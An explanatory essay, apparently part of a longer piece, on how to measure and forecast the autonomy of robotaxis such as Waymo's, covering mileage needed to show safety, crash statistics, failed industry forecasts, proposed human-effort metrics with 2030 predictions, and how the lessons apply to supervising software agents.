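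Sometimes a car makes a mistake and doesn't stop. After problems in construction zones in May 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides, made corrections and brought the rides back gradually from late July. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. This led to the California DMV's freeway ban six days later, which also cited a car that had tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city, but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel on freeways where it had already operated without them.

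### How many miles it takes to show safety

If takeovers can't show that a driverless car is safe, the obvious alternative is to count crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take. To show with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is no higher than some benchmark, it must drive this far without a failure:

miles = 3.0 / benchmark rate

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

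Waymo released its system before driving the 275 million miles that the death benchmark requires. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues put its total at more than 20 million autonomous miles, less than a tenth of that figure. Waymo says it approves each release through a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It later uses crash data to check that the approval was sound.

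Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58).

An IIHS study that used a separate method supports the direction of this result. After removing crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported to the police, IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

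The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require, but their figure assumes that nobody dies. Understanding AI's review includes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo car, was thrown into the path of another vehicle and died. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair test must count this one too, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

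Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Zhao and colleagues show how much extra driving such doubts can require. An assessor who was already 90% sure that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles without a death to conclude that it was at least as safe as they are. If the company then releases a new version, an assessor who is 99% sure that it is no more dangerous than the old one needs another 19 million miles, while one who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million. At four million miles a week, Waymo would take roughly ten months to drive that far, and would probably have replaced the new version by then.

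Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it can't be used to assess the construction zone errors on them. Remote staff were available to help the cars throughout all 271.3 million miles. The crash record is therefore good evidence that the cars and the people supporting them are safe together, but it can't show how much the cars depend on those people.

### What named forecasters expected

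People who led self-driving programmes had far more information than the public reports contain, yet several of the dates they forecast were badly wrong. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project became Waymo, which opened its driverless service three years after that deadline, at first only around Phoenix.

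In August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. Argo AI, the company developing Ford's self-driving system, closed in 2022, before any such service had begun.

In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. By September 2026, Tesla's driverless cars had driven about two million miles in total.

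Kalra and Paddock were too pessimistic when they wrote that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo came close to 275 million miles in ten years because its fleet grew to about 3,000 cars, from the 55 Google had when Kalra and Paddock were writing. But they were right that a company couldn't collect this evidence before launch.

These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember missed deadlines better than ones that were met. The forecasts are also about different achievements. Brin's was about public access, which came late. A forecast of cars that can drive anywhere in all conditions would still be unfulfilled, since Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist, according to IIHS. Koopman's forecast about edge cases may be impossible to score until someone defines "acceptable" handling.

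### Measures that would predict more

Forecasters would learn more from four other measures than from another decade of miles per disengagement.

**Rate in a fixed operating domain.** An analyst can calculate the rate separately for each kind of road, then combine the results in the same proportions every year. In the earlier example, a company's software became twice as good, but its published figure got worse because its tests moved to new areas. If the analyst keeps the first year's mix of 80% familiar streets and 20% new areas, the figure doubles from 16,667 to 33,333 miles per takeover, matching the improvement in the software. This method requires the company to keep reporting on familiar streets after it removes the safety driver.

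**Human minutes per unit of work.** In February 2026, Waymo's 70 remote agents were on duty for about 1,800 minutes per 10,000 miles. A driver averaging 25 mph would take 24,000 minutes to cover that distance. A full count should list the time of contractors, police officers and firefighters separately to test whether work has moved outside the company.

A company could report whether the car drove on, waited at the kerb, blocked a lane or crashed each time staff took more than two minutes to answer its request. This comes closest to measuring whether the car needs a person at all. A car that often requests help but can manage without it is more autonomous than one that rarely requests help but blocks the street whenever the answer is late.

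**Peak demand.** Days like the San Francisco blackout need their own figure, such as stops per car on the worst day of each quarter.

All four need a separate count of mistakes, because a car also makes fewer requests if it keeps driving when it should request help. California has begun to collect such a count. Inside Global Tech reports that since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. The number of notices depends on where officers are looking.

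### Predictions for 2030

The three answers predict different results for these measures. The thresholds below are judgements that assume a robotaxi fleet's total mileage doubles every year from 2026 to 2030, a 16-fold increase.

| | Interventions shrink towards zero | The rate levels off above zero | Work moves to other people and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in a fixed operating domain | At least 75% below 2026 and still falling | Falls at first, then flat for two years or more | Falls for remote staff, but rises for retrievals and other physical help |
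| Human minutes per 10,000 miles, including contractors and public employees | Down by at least 75% | Stops falling when the rate does | Down by less than 25%, with a larger share outside the company |
| Outcome when help is two minutes late | Almost every car drives on or waits out of traffic | A steady share of cars still block a lane | Police, passengers or contractors clear more of the stuck cars |
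| Peak demand | Worst days improve as fast as the average | New causes keep producing equally bad days | Emergency services and contractors handle more of the peak |
| Result that would count against it | Rate falls by less than half on the same streets | Rate falls by 75% or more, with no sign of slowing | Total minutes fall by 75%, with outside help included |

The 75% figure comes from a growth curve in which the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of total miles. If the tail of rare situations were much heavier (k = 0.8), 16 times the miles would cut the rate by only 43%. That result would be evidence against a rapid decline, but not against a slow decline towards zero.

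If the intervention rate had reached a floor, it would stop falling on the same streets, however far the fleet drove. If a company recorded 1,000 interventions a year there, chance would usually move the count by no more than about 6%, so an analyst could easily distinguish a fall of 43% from no change. Ruling out a lower floor would be much harder. A rate that had fallen by 75% by 2030 could still level off in 2032, because trends can change. Zoox's rate, for example, was flat in 2018 and 2019 and then improved rapidly.

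More than one of the answers can also be partly right. Remote requests could fall by 90% and total working time by half while retrievals stayed flat. A forecaster should therefore score each row separately.

Outsiders can currently score only parts of this table, because no company publishes its total human minutes or what happens when help comes late.

### How far this applies to software agents

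Driving interventions can be counted per mile, but software agents have no equivalent unit. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) points out that failure in many AI systems is hard to define by time, so researchers measure the share of tasks that go wrong. A forecaster using that measure has to keep the tasks comparable, just as a driving forecaster has to keep the streets comparable. METR's time horizon uses a fixed set of tasks for this purpose.

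Predicting autonomy is easier in one way for software agents, because a team can test each new version on the same past tasks before deploying it. A robotaxi company can do this only in simulation, since it can't recreate the same traffic on a real street.

The larger difference is that people can often undo an agent's mistakes. If an agent breaks a program, a developer can restore the previous version, whereas nobody can reverse a collision. Judged by working time alone, it makes sense to leave an agent unsupervised when

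share of tasks that go wrong × time to find and undo the damage < time to supervise a task

Suppose an agent fails at one task in five, each failure takes 20 minutes to find and undo, and supervision takes 15 minutes a task. Without supervision, failures take up an average of four minutes a task, so the developer should leave the agent alone, even though no one would accept a car that failed on a fifth of its trips. Unsupervised agents could therefore become common while their failure rate is still high, much as driverless taxis arrived while they still needed help.

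The calculation changes when an agent can send money, publish private data or delete the only copy of a file. If it destroys a customer's database once in 1,000 tasks, and 2,000 hours of work are lost each time, the average loss is two hours per task. A company could let the same agent edit code unsupervised and still require approval before it touches live data. Approvals per session might then level off because of the agent's permissions, however reliable it became.

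Undoing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it. People soon notice a robotaxi stuck in a junction, but a faulty calculation can sit in a program for months while other software starts to rely on it. Late discovery is a problem for agents in the way that late help is for robotaxis. A company could measure the delay by planting known errors in finished work and recording how long reviewers take to find them and how much other work has to be redone by then.
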